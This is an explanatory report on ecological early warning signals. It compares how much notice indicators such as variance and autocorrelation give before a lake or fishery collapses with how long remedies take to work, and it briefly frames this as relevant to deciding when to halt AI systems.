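# Warning lead time and intervention lag: when alarms of ecosystem collapse come in time to act, and what that implies for halting AI systems

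## What warning lead time and intervention lag mean

Early warning signals are statistics that ecologists compute from monitoring data and expect to change before an ecosystem collapses into a different condition. Over the past two decades researchers have looked for them in lakes, fisheries, grasslands, coral reefs and climate records. A signal helps a manager only if it comes early enough for people to notice it, agree on a remedy and carry it out, and for the ecosystem to respond, before the collapse. The warning lead time, which is the notice the signal gives, must therefore be longer than the intervention lag, which is the time an effective response takes. The same comparison applies to artificial intelligence, where the alarm may be a test result or an incident and the response may be to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use.

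### A lake on the way to a regime shift

A shallow lake can stay clear for a long time while receiving a little more phosphorus each year from farmland and sewage, even though phosphorus feeds algae. Rooted plants on the bottom hold the sediment in place, which keeps the water clear, and clear water lets through the light that the plants need. Dakos (2011), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, a doctoral thesis from Wageningen University, uses this loop to explain how a lake can stay clear even under a high nutrient load. Once the load becomes too high, the plants can no longer maintain the conditions for their own growth. They die back, loose sediment clouds the water, algae bloom, and new plants cannot settle.

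Ecologists call this a regime shift. *Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) defines a regime shift as a large, abrupt and long-lasting change in an ecosystem. The driver is the outside pressure that pushes the system towards the shift, here the phosphorus load. The threshold is the level of the driver beyond which the present state can no longer sustain itself. Many authors call this the "tipping point" or "bifurcation point".

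Going back is harder than going over. In the lake model of *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes*, clear and turbid water are both possible at any load between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day. A clear lake turns turbid at the upper value. It clears again only when the load has dropped to the lower one, about a third of the load that tipped it. Ecologists call this dependence on history hysteresis. Some lakes may not come back at all. A one-line model in *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques* follows the phosphorus X in a lake from one time step to the next:

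X(t+1) = X(t) − bX(t) + X(t)^q / (1 + X(t)^q) + a(t)

Here a is the phosphorus people add, bX is the phosphorus the lake loses, and the fraction is the phosphorus the sediment returns to the water. For some values of b and q, the sediment returns so much that the lake stays turbid even when a is zero. A warning that comes after such a lake has crossed the threshold is of very little use.

### Critical slowing down

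Most warning indicators rest on one property of systems near a threshold, critical slowing down. Let x be the state of the lake, for instance its quantity of algae, and let f(x) be the rate at which x changes while the driver holds still. At an equilibrium this rate is zero. Push the lake a small distance ε away from equilibrium, and ε then changes at a rate of about λε, where λ is the slope of f at the equilibrium. If λ is negative, the disturbance fades as e^(λt) and falls to about 37% of its first size after the return time

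τ = 1/|λ|

A model with several variables has several recovery rates, and the one closest to zero, the dominant eigenvalue, determines how fast the system recovers. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, apply this to the fold bifurcation, the type of threshold ecologists use most often, where a stable state and an unstable one meet and both vanish. As the system approaches this threshold, the dominant eigenvalue goes to zero and the return time grows without limit.

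The effect on monitoring data follows from one more equation. Weather, inflows and chance births and deaths disturb a lake all the time. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, a paper on market crashes that uses the same mathematics, writes the deviation x from equilibrium as

dx = −αx dt + σ dW

where α is the recovery rate |λ|, σ is the strength of the random shocks and dW is white noise. The variance of x is then σ²/(2α), and the correlation between two observations a time Δt apart is e^(−αΔt). As α shrinks, both rise. Each shock is still present when the next arrives, so the deviations pile up, and each observation resembles the one before it. Ecologists measure the resemblance as lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between successive observations.

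How early the rise becomes visible depends on how α falls as the driver advances. The simplest equation with a fold is dx/dt = r − x², where r is the distance still to go before the threshold. Its stable state is √r and its recovery rate is 2√r. Starting at r = 1 and sampling once per time unit, the formulas above give these values:

| Share of the way to the threshold | Recovery rate | Return time | Variance (start = 1) | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
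|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 0.82 |

Dakos is right that slowing down typically starts far from the threshold, since every row differs from the one above it. But the recovery rate falls as much in the last quarter of the distance to the threshold as in the first three quarters. The variance only doubles over the first three quarters, then grows fivefold between 75% and 99%. Indicators of this kind therefore give a strong signal only when little time is left. The bottom row is also idealized, because the formulas assume that the driver changes slowly compared with the system's recovery, and close to the threshold recovery becomes so slow that no real driver meets this condition.

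### From a record to an alarm

A warning indicator is a statistic, usually variance or lag-1 autocorrelation, that should change in monitoring data before a regime shift. Analysts compute it in a rolling window. They take the most recent observations, say the last 50, subtract any smooth trend or seasonal cycle, and calculate the statistic on what remains. When a new observation comes in, they drop the oldest one and calculate again, which produces a time series of the indicator. To test whether the indicator is rising, they commonly use Kendall's τ (unrelated to the return time), which compares every pair of values and runs from −1, if later values are always lower, to +1, if they are always higher. An alarm is a rule based on the indicator, such as sounding when τ reaches a value that chance would rarely produce. Biggs and colleagues prefer to define a critical level of the indicator rather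 than look for a change in it.

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, applied the procedure to a simulated resource under grazing. They raised the grazing rate steadily from 1 to 2.6771 over 1,000 time steps. The threshold was about 2.604, and the resource collapsed near step 970. Lag-1 autocorrelation, calculated with a window of 485 points after the trend was removed, rose almost in a straight line. Its Kendall's τ was 0.944, which means that the later value was higher in about 97% of pairs. To see how often chance alone produces such trends, they repeated the calculation on 1,000 artificial records that imitated the fluctuations of the original.

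The exercise shows that the signal exists, but not when an alarm would have sounded, because the team knew where the collapse was in the record and cut the record there. Filling a window also takes time. A window of 485 points spans 40 years of monthly samples or 16 months of daily ones. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cite a guideline of at least 30 to 50 observations per window, which means about one year of weekly lake samples but 30 to 50 years of an annual fish survey. Shorter windows follow change more closely but give noisier estimates.

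Indicators can miss a coming shift or give a false alarm when there is none. The variance formula includes the strength of shocks, σ, as well as α, so doubling the strength of the shocks quadruples a lake's variance even if its stability has not changed. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) recommends trying several window lengths and trusting a signal only when variance and autocorrelation show similar trends, because a single severe drought can raise variance without raising autocorrelation. Phosphorus pollution may cause a milder form of this error. According to lecture slides from ICTP, the physics institute in Trieste, phosphorus that builds up in farmland soil raises both the mean and the variance of the phosphorus reaching the lake. The variance in the water would then reflect both the more variable input and the loss of stability, and so overstate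 that loss.

A missed alarm is a shift that comes with no warning, or with a warning too late to use. Shifts caused by a sudden shock, or by a driver that changes faster than the system can follow, may give no sign that recovery is slowing. In some ecological models, recovery speeds up near a threshold and both indicators fall, so a test that looks only for increases will miss this pattern.

### The two intervals

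Warning lead time is the time from an alarm to the moment when the shift would occur if nobody acted. It is hard to measure outside a model, because if a manager acts on the alarm and succeeds, the shift never happens. Simulations avoid this problem. *Eigenvector rotation precedes eigenvalue-based early-warning signals* (2026) uses six simulated systems with known tipping points and measures the time from an indicator's first deviation of more than two standard deviations to the tipping point. This rule can overstate lead time, because normally distributed noise exceeds two standard deviations about 5% of the time, so the first deviation in a long record may be noise.

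Intervention lag is the time from an alarm until action has taken effect. For convenience, this report divides it into detection, decision, implementation and system response. These categories do not come from any one study.

Detection begins when the indicator crosses its alarm level and ends when the people responsible accept that it has. During this time, laboratories process samples, and analysts rule out a drought or a new sensor as the cause. The time needed to collect enough data for the indicator to cross the level is not part of detection, but it shortens the warning lead time. Decision is the time authorities take to choose a remedy.

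How long implementation takes depends mostly on the driver. Managers can cut a quickly controllable driver, such as angling, within a season or a few years. They can reduce a slowly controllable driver, such as lost shoreline habitat or phosphorus stored in soil, only over decades. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*, the ecologist Stephen Carpenter concluded that the damage to a heavily studied lake enriched by farm runoff was "not reversible unless there are substantial changes in soil management". Schindler (2012), in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, concludes that reducing phosphorus input is the only method with proven success.

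System response is the time the ecosystem takes to respond once the driver has changed. Inertia is the tendency to keep moving towards a shift after people have cut its cause, because of stored material or slow recovery. Contamin and Ellison (2009) name it as one of two key factors in using indicators to prevent a shift. Meyers recounts for the Resilience Alliance, a research network, that a new wastewater plant at Shagawa Lake in Minnesota cut external phosphorus by 80% from 1973. By 1981 the oxygen-starved conditions had still not reversed, because the sediment kept releasing phosphorus. Shagawa had already shifted, so this was a failed recovery rather than a failed attempt to prevent a shift, but a lake that has not yet crossed its threshold can hold the same kind of store.

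The required lead time is the shortest warning lead time with which a given intervention still averts the shift. An alarm is useful if

warning lead time ≥ required lead time

Asking whether a warning leaves enough time to act is stricter than asking whether an indicator moves before a shift. A project report to the US Environmental Protection Agency describes a model in which the variance of phosphorus in a lake's water rises before the lake crosses a threshold, and suggests that a manager could use this signal to cut inputs in time. But in a different model, Biggs and colleagues found that large increases in indicators often came too late.

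### A worked example

In this invented example, a driver of a lake's collapse rises by 1 unit a year. After the alarm, officials take 5 years to confirm it and settle on a plan, and the driver climbs 5 units in that time. The plan then changes the driver's rate evenly from +1 to −1 unit a year over 10 years. The driver keeps climbing for the first 5 of those years, at an average of half a unit a year, which adds 2.5 units, and then falls. It therefore climbs 7.5 units after the alarm. At its original rate it would have climbed that far in 7.5 years, so the alarm must come at least 7.5 years before the driver would cross the threshold if nobody acted.

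With v for the rate of rise, d for the delay, T for the length of the transition and w for the final rate of fall, the further climb is

vd + v²T / (2(v + w))

The second term is the area of a triangle, because the rate falls linearly from v to zero in vT/(v + w) years. Dividing the whole expression by v gives the required lead time in years, d + vT/(2(v + w)).

The required lead time can be shorter than the intervention lag. In the example, the driver peaks 10 years after the alarm and reaches its full rate of decline after 15, yet 7.5 years of notice are enough because the driver takes longer to cover the remaining distance once it begins to slow. A quickly controllable driver, with a one-year delay and a one-year transition, needs only 1.25 years of notice. A slowly controllable one, with the same 5-year delay as the example but a 40-year transition, needs 15. If the plan can stop the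 increase but not reverse it (w = 0), the original case needs 10 years instead of 7.5.

A faster-rising driver does harm mainly by shortening the warning. Suppose the indicator always sounds when the driver is 10 units short of the threshold. If the driver rises 1 unit a year, the alarm gives 10 years of warning and 7.5 are required, so it comes in time. If the driver rises 2 units a year and everything else stays the same, the required time increases only to about 8.3 years, but the warning falls to 5, so the alarm comes too late.

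The sum treats the crossing of the threshold as the shift itself, but the two can happen at different times. In the grazing simulation of Dakos and colleagues, the driver passed the threshold at about step 956, by interpolation, and the collapse came about 14 steps later. Such a delay leaves room for an overshoot, a temporary crossing that managers reverse before the shift is complete, and would make the 7.5-year requirement longer than strictly necessary. Inertia lengthens the requirement, to 10.5 years if stored phosphorus adds the equivalent of 3 more units after the driver peaks. Random shocks also cut the time available because, as Dakos observes, they will often set off a shift well before the threshold.

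## A simulated fishery: causes that can be cut quickly or only slowly

The lake in the worked example had one driver and one remedy. Biggs and colleagues asked how much warning managers need to prevent the collapse of a simulated fishery threatened by both angling, which they can cut quickly, and shoreline building, whose damage takes decades to undo. The study had northern Wisconsin in mind, where sport fishing supports much of the economy. EPOnline's *Does Nature Have Leading Indicators of Disaster?*, a press account of the study, names the two local problems as overfishing and the loss of lakeside trees to house building.

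### The food web and its two stable states

The model has two kinds of fish, a fish-eating predator (piscivore) and a smaller prey fish that lives mainly on plankton (planktivore). Adult predators eat the prey fish. Both the prey fish and the adult predators eat the predator's young, according to Heßler and Kamps (2022), who re-ran the model in *Quantifying resilience and the risk of regime shifts under strong correlated noise*. Young predators escape by hiding among trees that have fallen into shallow water. Carpenter told EPOnline that such wood gives fish both shelter and food. The prey fish also have a refuge, and some of them keep moving out of it, so the predators never wipe them out.

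During each simulated year, the fish feed and hide while anglers remove adult predators. At the end of each year, the model updates the predator population in one step to account for maturing and reproduction. Random shocks to the number of prey fish represent weather and other chance events.

This food web can settle into two states. When adult predators are plentiful, they keep prey fish scarce, and enough young predators survive to replace the adults. When adults are few, prey fish multiply and eat the young, so the adults are never replaced. In the version that Heßler and Kamps ran, prey fish abundance is below 1 on the model's scale in the first state and about 100 in the second. The predators are extinct in the second state, so no cut in fishing could bring them back without restocking.

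Something similar is happening on the Swedish coast of the Baltic Sea. *Predation and spatial connectivity interact to shape ecosystem resilience to an ongoing regime shift* describes how the three-spined stickleback is replacing perch and pike, which normally eat it, by eating their eggs and larvae. Either the stickleback or its predators tend to dominate a bay completely, as expected of a system with two stable states.

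A rough sum shows where the threshold in the model comes from. Suppose anglers remove adults at a constant rate of h a year. A fraction e^(−h) of the adults is then alive at the end of the year. Leaving natural deaths aside, the adult population holds steady when

e^(−h) + j = 1

where j is the number of young that reach adulthood for each adult. Angling lowers the first term. Loss of fallen wood lowers j, and so does an increase in prey fish. Heßler and Kamps give the harvest rates at which the model's behaviour changes, and the sum converts them into shares of the adult stock.

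| Harvest rate (h) | What happens in the model | Adults left after a year's fishing | Share the young must replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Drastic cut, used to test for rescue | 90% | 10% |
| 1.38 | Predators persist | 25% | 75% |
| 1.78 | Threshold | 17% | 83% |
| 2.23 | Point of no return | 11% | 89% |

The young can make up the losses up to a harvest rate of about 1.78. Above that rate they fall short every year, by a little at first. As the adults decline, the prey fish increase, j drops, and the next year's shortfall is larger. The fish in the model withstand fishing that removes four-fifths of the adults each year, so the model's harvest rates are no guide to quotas for a real lake.

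### Ten years late or forty-five years early

For each driver, the team examined how close to the threshold the fishery could come, or how far past it, before the remedy stopped working. Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009), a news report for which Biggs gave an interview, gives the figures. When angling caused the decline, cutting the harvest could still prevent a permanent change 10 years into the shift. When shoreline development caused it, managers had to begin restoring habitat at least 45 years before the shift started. The paper's abstract makes the same contrast without numbers, so the direction of the result is better supported than the exact years.

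Rescue after the threshold is possible because fish populations take years to respond. *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (Lade and Gross, 2012) uses the same fishery as a test case and calls this lag bifurcation delay: the old stable state has vanished, but the population has not yet moved far from it. Cutting fishing during the delay restores the old state while enough adults remain for the population to return to it. This is an overshoot in the sense defined earlier. Reducing h from 2.2 to 0.1 raises the share of adults that survive the year from 11% to 90%, so the young need to replace only a tenth of the stock. Past the point of no return, there are so many prey fish, and so few adults to eat them, that the young cannot replace even that tenth.

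Restoring habitat affects only j, and slowly. A seedling planted on the shore today provides no shelter in the lake until it has grown, died and fallen in. Carpenter told EPOnline that warnings come in time if policy can be swift, but not if there are delays. For lost habitat, he said, "it takes too long to grow the trees".

Both figures count from the day the remedy starts, so managers must add the time they need for detection and decision. If that takes 5 years, as in the worked example, the alarm for shoreline loss has to come 50 years before the shift begins, but the alarm for overfishing can come as late as 5 years after the shift begins. In Contamin and Ellison's lake model, by contrast, managers need at least 20 years of warning even when management is rapid and intensive.

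The 45 years apply only to regrowing the trees. In the sum above, a fishing ban raises the survival of adults whatever caused the decline, so managers who lose habitat could close the fishery while the trees grow. This would help only where anglers had been taking many fish. Managers could also fell trees into the water, which would provide shelter within a season if the shore still had trees. Either measure would let them act quickly on part of the problem. Carpenter's conclusion that nobody can act fast enough against habitat destruction therefore holds for regrowing the trees but may not hold for every measure.

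### When the indicators rose

Biggs told Environmental Research Web that theorists had already shown that rising variance, changing skewness (how lopsided the spread of values is) and rising autoregression would give advance warning. She said nobody had asked whether the warning would come early enough to act on. Biggs and colleagues found that in the simulated fishery it mostly did not, because the indicators increased strongly only once a shift had started. A manager who can cut angling at once could still act in time, but one who has to regrow trees would be decades too late. According to the summary from Biggs's institute in Stockholm, the indicators are useful only if managers can change the driver rapidly and do so as soon as the warning appears.

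Carpenter is more hopeful in EPOnline, where he says that signs of harm were detectable before the breakdown in both cases. The two statements are compatible if the early signs were small. A researcher who knows that a collapse follows can see a small rise, but a manager has to tell it apart from ordinary fluctuation.

The structure of the food web helps to explain the late rise. Over a few weeks the number of adult predators, A, hardly changes. A small surplus of prey fish then disappears through two processes, exchange with the refuge at some rate D and predation at a rate cA that is proportional to the number of adults. The recovery rate of the prey fish is therefore

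α = D + cA

and their variance is σ²/(2α), as in the previous section. Suppose that exchange with the refuge is one-tenth as strong as predation when the adults are at full number. If half of the adults disappear, the variance rises by a factor of only 1.8. If 90% disappear, it rises 5.5-fold. The adults decline fastest after the threshold, when the young no longer replace them, so the variance in prey fish increases most at that stage. On this reasoning the indicator is an indirect count of the adult predators, and a manager who surveyed the adults themselves would notice the halving at least as soon.

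Rolling windows add further delay. Heßler and Kamps used windows of 750 observations and found that their method needs about 50 observations a year. At that sampling rate a window covers 15 years, so five years after a shift begins, two-thirds of the window's data still come from before the shift.

Few agencies sample a lake 50 times a year. Lade and Gross note that Biggs and colleagues calculated variance from data collected much more often than once a year. When they recalculated it from annual values alone, it rose only during or after the transition. Heßler and Kamps then tested the standard indicators against three levels of noise, including noise in which one disturbance tends to resemble the last. The standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how often extreme values occur) were all unreliable. Autocorrelation worked, provided the seasonal cycle was removed first. An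 earlier test on the same model had rated the standard deviation best, so the ranking of the indicators depends on the details of the test. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) reports that variance, autocorrelation and skewness remain widely used despite newer methods based on machine learning and model comparison.

### Acting at a fixed level

An alarm based on change, such as the Kendall's τ rule described earlier, shows that an indicator is rising but not how close the threshold is, since a 50% rise can happen near it or far away. Biggs and colleagues prefer critical levels, which are fixed values of an indicator at which managers must act. Ideally, such a level would mark the point where one stable state gives way to another. Heßler and Kamps repeat three conditions for using critical levels in practice: researchers must define the levels, link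 them to an ecosystem impact that is sustainable in the long run, and find indicators whose levels carry over reasonably well between types of ecosystem.

Variance does badly on the last condition because, as noted earlier, stronger shocks raise it even when stability has not changed. To get around such problems Biggs and colleagues offered a new indicator, the spectral density ratio. Spectral density measures how much of the variance in a record comes from fluctuations of a given frequency, and a ratio compares the density at different frequencies. In the equation for critical slowing down, the density at angular frequency ω is proportional to σ²/(α² + ω²). The ratio of a slow frequency ω₁ to a fast one ω₂ is then

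(α² + ω₂²) / (α² + ω₁²)

and the strength of the shocks, σ, cancels out. For a slow fluctuation with one cycle in 10 time units and a fast one with one cycle per time unit, the recovery rates tabulated in the previous section give a ratio of about 10 at the start. It is 29 at three-quarters of the way to the threshold, 50 at 90% and 91 at 99%, and it can never exceed 100. Any system that obeys the equation has the same ceiling for these two frequencies, however strong its shocks are.

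Real shocks often vary slowly, as when one dry year follows another. This adds variance to the slow fluctuations and raises the ratio even in a stable lake, so an alarm threshold set for one lake may give false alarms in another.

A critical level tied to the switch between stable states also has a limit that better statistics cannot remove, because the right level depends on the remedy. An indicator that marked the switch exactly would be early enough for managers to act on angling, since they have some years left after the switch, but more than four decades too late for shoreline loss. Suppose the driver in the simple equation takes 100 years, at one time unit a year, to cover the whole distance to the threshold. Managers who need 45 years of notice would have to act when the ratio reaches about 19, while those who need 5 years could wait until about 67. From a starting value of 10, a rise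 to 67 is unmistakable, but a rise to 19 in a short, noisy record could easily be chance.

Two later indicators for the same fishery also have a fixed reference value. Heßler and Kamps estimate the drift slope (the λ of the previous section) from data, so it should reach zero at the shift. In their simulations, with the seasonal cycle removed, it reached zero near the point of no return or the collapse itself, so a manager who waited for zero would usually have acted too late. They conclude that its upward trend is visible early enough for successful action, but this again leaves open how large a rise should trigger action.

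Lade and Gross estimated an eigenvalue from yearly catches and fish counts, combined with outside knowledge such as the natural death and reproduction rates of adult predators. In a model with yearly steps, this eigenvalue reaches one, rather than zero, at the threshold. It gave a much clearer signal than the variance calculated from the same annual data. Lade and Gross called the signal "possibly *too* early", which is a drawback if the remedy is to close a fishery.

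### One model, known equations, an assumed pace

Heßler and Kamps, and separately Lade and Gross, worked with the same model as Biggs and colleagues. Their agreement that simple indicators perform poorly in it shows that the result is reproducible, but it is not independent evidence about fisheries in general. The model has some grounding, since researchers developed it from a series of whole-lake experiments, and Biggs and colleagues say that it represents features common to a broad class of regime shifts. *Predicting climate tipping points* (2010) treats the fishery as an analogue for geo-engineering, where planners would also need to know how fast a remedy must follow once a system has tipped.

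Researchers know a simulation's equations, so they can rerun the same lake, starting the remedy a year later each time, to find the last year that works. A manager has only one lake and cannot see the point of no return, so nobody could safely plan to use the ten years of grace that follow the threshold in the model. This weakens the advice to wait for a clear signal when the driver can be controlled quickly, because waiting is safe only for someone who knows how long the grace period lasts.

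The grace period also depends on how fast fishing pressure rises and how sharply managers cut it. In the runs by Heßler and Kamps, the threshold and the point of no return lie 0.45 apart in harvest rate. If the rate rose by 0.045 a year, the fishery would cross that gap in 10 years, and a faster rise would leave less time. Heßler and Kamps define the point of no return by assuming an abrupt cut to almost no fishing. A partial cut, or one phased in over several seasons, would have to start sooner. A later section covers how long it can take to close a real fishery.

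The 45-year figure likewise depends on how fast developers clear the shore and how fast trees grow, both of which vary from place to place. The contrast between the two drivers follows from the formula for required lead time in the previous section, where a longer transition always requires earlier notice, so it does not depend on these particular numbers. The finding that indicators rise strongly only after the shift has begun is less general, since it depends on which species managers monitor, how often they sample and how much they already know about the food web.

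## A simulated lake: decades of warning needed, sometimes only years obtained

Managers of the simulated fishery could still act after the shift had begun if angling was the cause, but not if lost shoreline was. The source also matters when phosphorus pollutes a lake. A factory can shut a discharge pipe in a day, but farmland holds decades of fertiliser that is hard to remove. Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, built both sources into one lake model. They measured how long before the shift a remedy had to begin and how early an alarm could be relied on to sound. Biggs and colleagues had concluded that managers often have only a limited window in which to act, and the lake model gives the length of that window for each source.

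### Phosphorus in soil, water and sediment

The model comes from Carpenter and William Brock, with parameter values estimated for Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Contamin and Ellison added industrial discharge to it. The model tracks three stocks of phosphorus, all in grams per square metre of lake: U in the soil of the surrounding land, X in the water and M in the sediment.

dU/dt = Fa − cUH

dX/dt = Fi + cUH(1 + ε dW₁/dt) − (s + h)X + M R(X)(r + σ dW₂/dt)

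dM/dt = sX − bM − M R(X)(r + σ dW₂/dt)

The top equation tracks the phosphorus in the soil. Fa is the phosphorus that fertiliser, dust and weathering add each year, minus what farmers remove with the harvest. Each year a fraction c of the soil's phosphorus, 0.00115 or just over 0.1%, washes into the lake. H is a random multiplier with an average of 1 that represents wet and dry years. In about one year in six, it increases the amount washed into the lake by a third or more.

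The water receives this leak and the industrial discharge, Fi. It loses phosphorus to the sediment at a rate s of 0.7 a year and through the outflow at a rate h of 0.15 a year. The last term in the middle equation is recycling, the phosphorus that the sediment releases back into the water. The sediment gains whatever settles and loses whatever recycles, and deep burial removes a further 0.1% a year (b). W₁ and W₂ are random noise from irregular rain and from wind that stirs up the bottom, and their strengths, ε and σ, are both 0.01.

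How much the sediment gives back depends on how much phosphorus is already in the water:

R(X) = X^q / (m^q + X^q)

R runs from 0 to 1 and multiplies the maximum recycling rate r, which is 0.019 a year. It reaches one half when X, the phosphorus in the water, equals m, or 2.4 grams. The exponent q is 8, which makes R rise very steeply. When X goes from 0.76 to 1.35, R goes from 0.0001 to 0.01, so recycling grows a hundredfold while phosphorus less than doubles. R reaches 0.1 when X is 1.8. The extra recycling raises X further, and this feedback causes the regime shift. Contamin and Ellison counted a lake as having shifted once the average X passed 2.4.

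The equations also give the threshold. Leaving out the noise and setting all three rates of change to zero yields the total yearly input F that holds the water at a given X:

F = X [h + sb / (b + rR(X))]

As X rises from zero, F climbs to a peak of about 1.0 gram per square metre a year and then falls. A clear lake cannot last indefinitely with a constant input above that peak, but it can last for decades because the sediment takes centuries to fill. In the industrial runs, the total input rose linearly from 0.3 to 1.5 grams over 300 years, so it passed 1.0 in year 175. The shift came only between years 225 and 275.

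### Why a pipe stops and a field does not

Phosphorus leaves the water at a combined rate of 0.85 a year, so if recycling is still slight, only 37% of the excess remains about 14 months after a discharge stops. Even when the team stopped the discharge in year 300, after the shift, the simulated lake became clear again fairly quickly.

In the farm runs they raised Fa from 0.3 to 10 grams over the same 300 years, a moderate schedule given that an estimate for the real Lake Mendota is 14.6. By year 245, around the time of the shift, farmers were adding about 8 grams a year, but only about 1.3 were reaching the lake and the rest stayed in the soil.

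If farmers then stop using fertiliser altogether, the soil's phosphorus and the leak both shrink as e^(−0.00115t), because in this model the soil loses phosphorus only through the leak. The leak is about 1% smaller after ten years and 6% smaller after fifty, and takes some 600 years to halve. Stopping the fertiliser keeps the leak from growing but hardly reduces it. Carpenter made the same point about the real lake, telling the University of Wisconsin–Madison that it could shift to an extremely degraded state "even if we shut off the phosphorus tomorrow".

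A partial cut achieves even less. About 70 years before the shift, farmers in the model add 6 grams a year and the lake receives about 0.8. If they halved the input, 3 grams a year would still enter the soil and less than 1 would leave it, so the stock in the soil would keep growing and the leak into the lake would keep rising, though more slowly.

The leak also speeds up as the stock builds. It grows by about 0.0035 grams a year in year 100 and 0.0066 in year 200, while the industrial input rises by a steady 0.004. A farm-polluted lake therefore approaches its threshold fastest at the end, when an alarm is most likely to sound.

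### How early the remedy had to start

To find the required lead time, Contamin and Ellison ran each schedule until the lake shifted and noted the year. They then went back one year, two years and so on, and each time restarted the run with a management response. The responses differed in how many years passed before anything happened, how many more the cut took, and how much of the input remained at the end:

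- slow: 10 years of waiting, 50 years to complete, half of the input left
- intermediate: 5 years of waiting, 10 years to complete, a tenth left
- rapid: no waiting, 2 years to complete, nothing left

They ran every combination 200 times, because the random terms make each run different, and simulated 500 years of the lake in each run. The waiting period represents, for example, the time it takes to persuade an industry to stop discharging. These warning requirements therefore include decision time, unlike the fishery's 10 and 45 years.

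When all the extra phosphorus came from industry, even the slow response prevented the shift if it began 30 years ahead. With farm phosphorus, the rapid response had to begin at least 35 years ahead and the slow one at least 70. The rapid response needed 35 years even though nobody in that scenario delays and farmers stop all net additions within two years, probably because the leak declines very slowly. The remedy keeps the lake roughly as it was at the time of the alarm, and the lake must then get through every later wet year, so it must still be well short of the threshold when the remedy starts. The 70 years look like a minimum, since half of the farm input still exceeds the leak and the soil would keep accumulating phosphorus.

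That long before the shift, there is little to see. R reached 0.001 about 60 years before the farm-driven shift and 0.01 about 22 years before. With the model's starting value of roughly 250 grams in the sediment, an R of 0.001 returns about 0.005 grams a year to the water, or around half of one per cent of what the lake receives from the soil. Managers capable of only the slow response would have to act before recycling reached even that level.

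Late action still did some good. The sooner managers intervened, the sooner a lake that had shifted became clear again.

### Six indicators

Each simulated summer yields 36 values of phosphorus in the water, and Contamin and Ellison calculated six indicators from them. One is simply X itself, as a control, to show whether the statistics improve on watching the phosphorus. Three are standard deviations within the year, measured around different baselines:

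- SD uses the year's average.
- SD-DLM uses the prediction of a simple two-parameter lake model that the manager updates every year.
- SD-rec uses a straight line through the summer's values, which removes the lake's gradual adjustment to the pulse of phosphorus that enters each spring.

The fifth, called SPEC, is the highest spectral density among the 36 values. It is large when phosphorus repeatedly spikes and drops back. The last, a₀, is the recycling parameter in the simple lake model.

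Most of these indicators rely on wind stirring phosphorus out of the sediment in bursts, which adds fast fluctuations to a record, whereas critical slowing down adds slow ones. The random part of recycling in the equations is M R(X)σ, so it grows a hundredfold as R rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. When the team set σ to zero, every indicator performed poorly.

The bursts must stand out against the noise from rain, which has a strength of ε times the soil leak. Since ε and σ are equal, the bursts exceed the rain noise once M R exceeds the leak. In the farm runs, the leak is close to 1 gram, so with 250 grams in the sediment this happens at an R of about 0.004, which the lake reaches between 60 and 22 years before the shift. In the industrial runs, the leak stays at 0.3 grams, so the bursts stand out at less than a third of that R. Contamin and Ellison conclude that a coming shift is harder to detect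 when the rising source is also the noisiest.

An indicator's power is the logarithm of its largest year-to-year jump after recycling had begun divided by its largest jump in an equally long stretch before. Power is zero if the indicator behaves the same way before and after. Each combination of noise levels was simulated 500 times. SPEC and SD-rec did best, and in the noisiest farm runs both still had some power 30 years before the shift. SD and SD-DLM added little to the phosphorus readings themselves, and a₀ gave no signal.

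### The alarm and its error score

Power is a measure for researchers, because it requires knowing when recycling began. A manager needs a rule that works year by year, and the study's rule has four steps:

1. Record the first twenty jumps in the indicator.
2. Each year, check whether there has been another jump.
3. Compare it with a limit, the average of the twenty recorded jumps plus FAC times their standard deviation. FAC is a number that sets how cautious the alarm is.
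4. If the jump exceeds the limit, sound the alarm. Otherwise add it to the list, drop the oldest jump and go on.

This rule needs at least twenty years of records before it can raise an alarm. It also works better for sudden changes than gradual ones, because if the jumps grow a little each year, the larger ones enter the list and raise the limit that later jumps have to exceed.

For any given amount of notice, an alarm can fail by coming too late to provide it. It can also come too early, which Contamin and Ellison define as before R has reached 0.0001, more than a century before the shift. They combine the two failures into one score:

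error = (% of runs with an early alarm) + 5 × (% of runs with a late alarm)

Late alarms count five times as heavily as early ones because a missed shift does more damage than an unnecessary precaution. The authors call the factor of 5 arbitrary and say that other weights would not change the results qualitatively. With this weighting, the score can go as high as 500%, so it is not the share of shifts that the alarm misses. A score of 30% could mean that 30% of alarms came too early and none too late, or that 6% came too late and none too early. A score below 30% means that fewer than 6% of runs had a late alarm.

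The two best indicators, SPEC and SD-rec, kept the score below 30% up to 40 years before an industrial shift but only up to about 5 years before a farm-driven one. Many individual alarms in the farm runs may have come earlier, but a manager could count on only about 5 years' notice.

| Source of rising phosphorus | Notice needed, rapid response | Notice needed, slow response | Notice the best alarms reliably gave | Margin |
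|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial discharge | at most 30 years | 30 years | up to 40 years | 10 years or more to spare |
| Farm phosphorus in soil | at least 35 years | at least 70 years | about 5 years | 30 to 65 years short |

With industrial discharge, the warning lead time exceeds the required lead time even when managers respond slowly. For farm phosphorus, it falls at least 30 years short even if managers act without delay. Farm phosphorus takes the longest to control and also gives the shortest warning, because the soil that stores it also passes on the variation between wet and dry years.

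These lead times also somewhat overstate how well the alarm works. For each indicator, the researchers used the value of FAC that gave the lowest error, which they could find only because they knew when every simulated lake had shifted. Phosphorus also rose in every run until the lake shifted, so each early alarm counted in the error score was a premature warning of a shift that did occur. The score therefore does not measure how often the rule would trigger an alarm at a lake that was in no danger.

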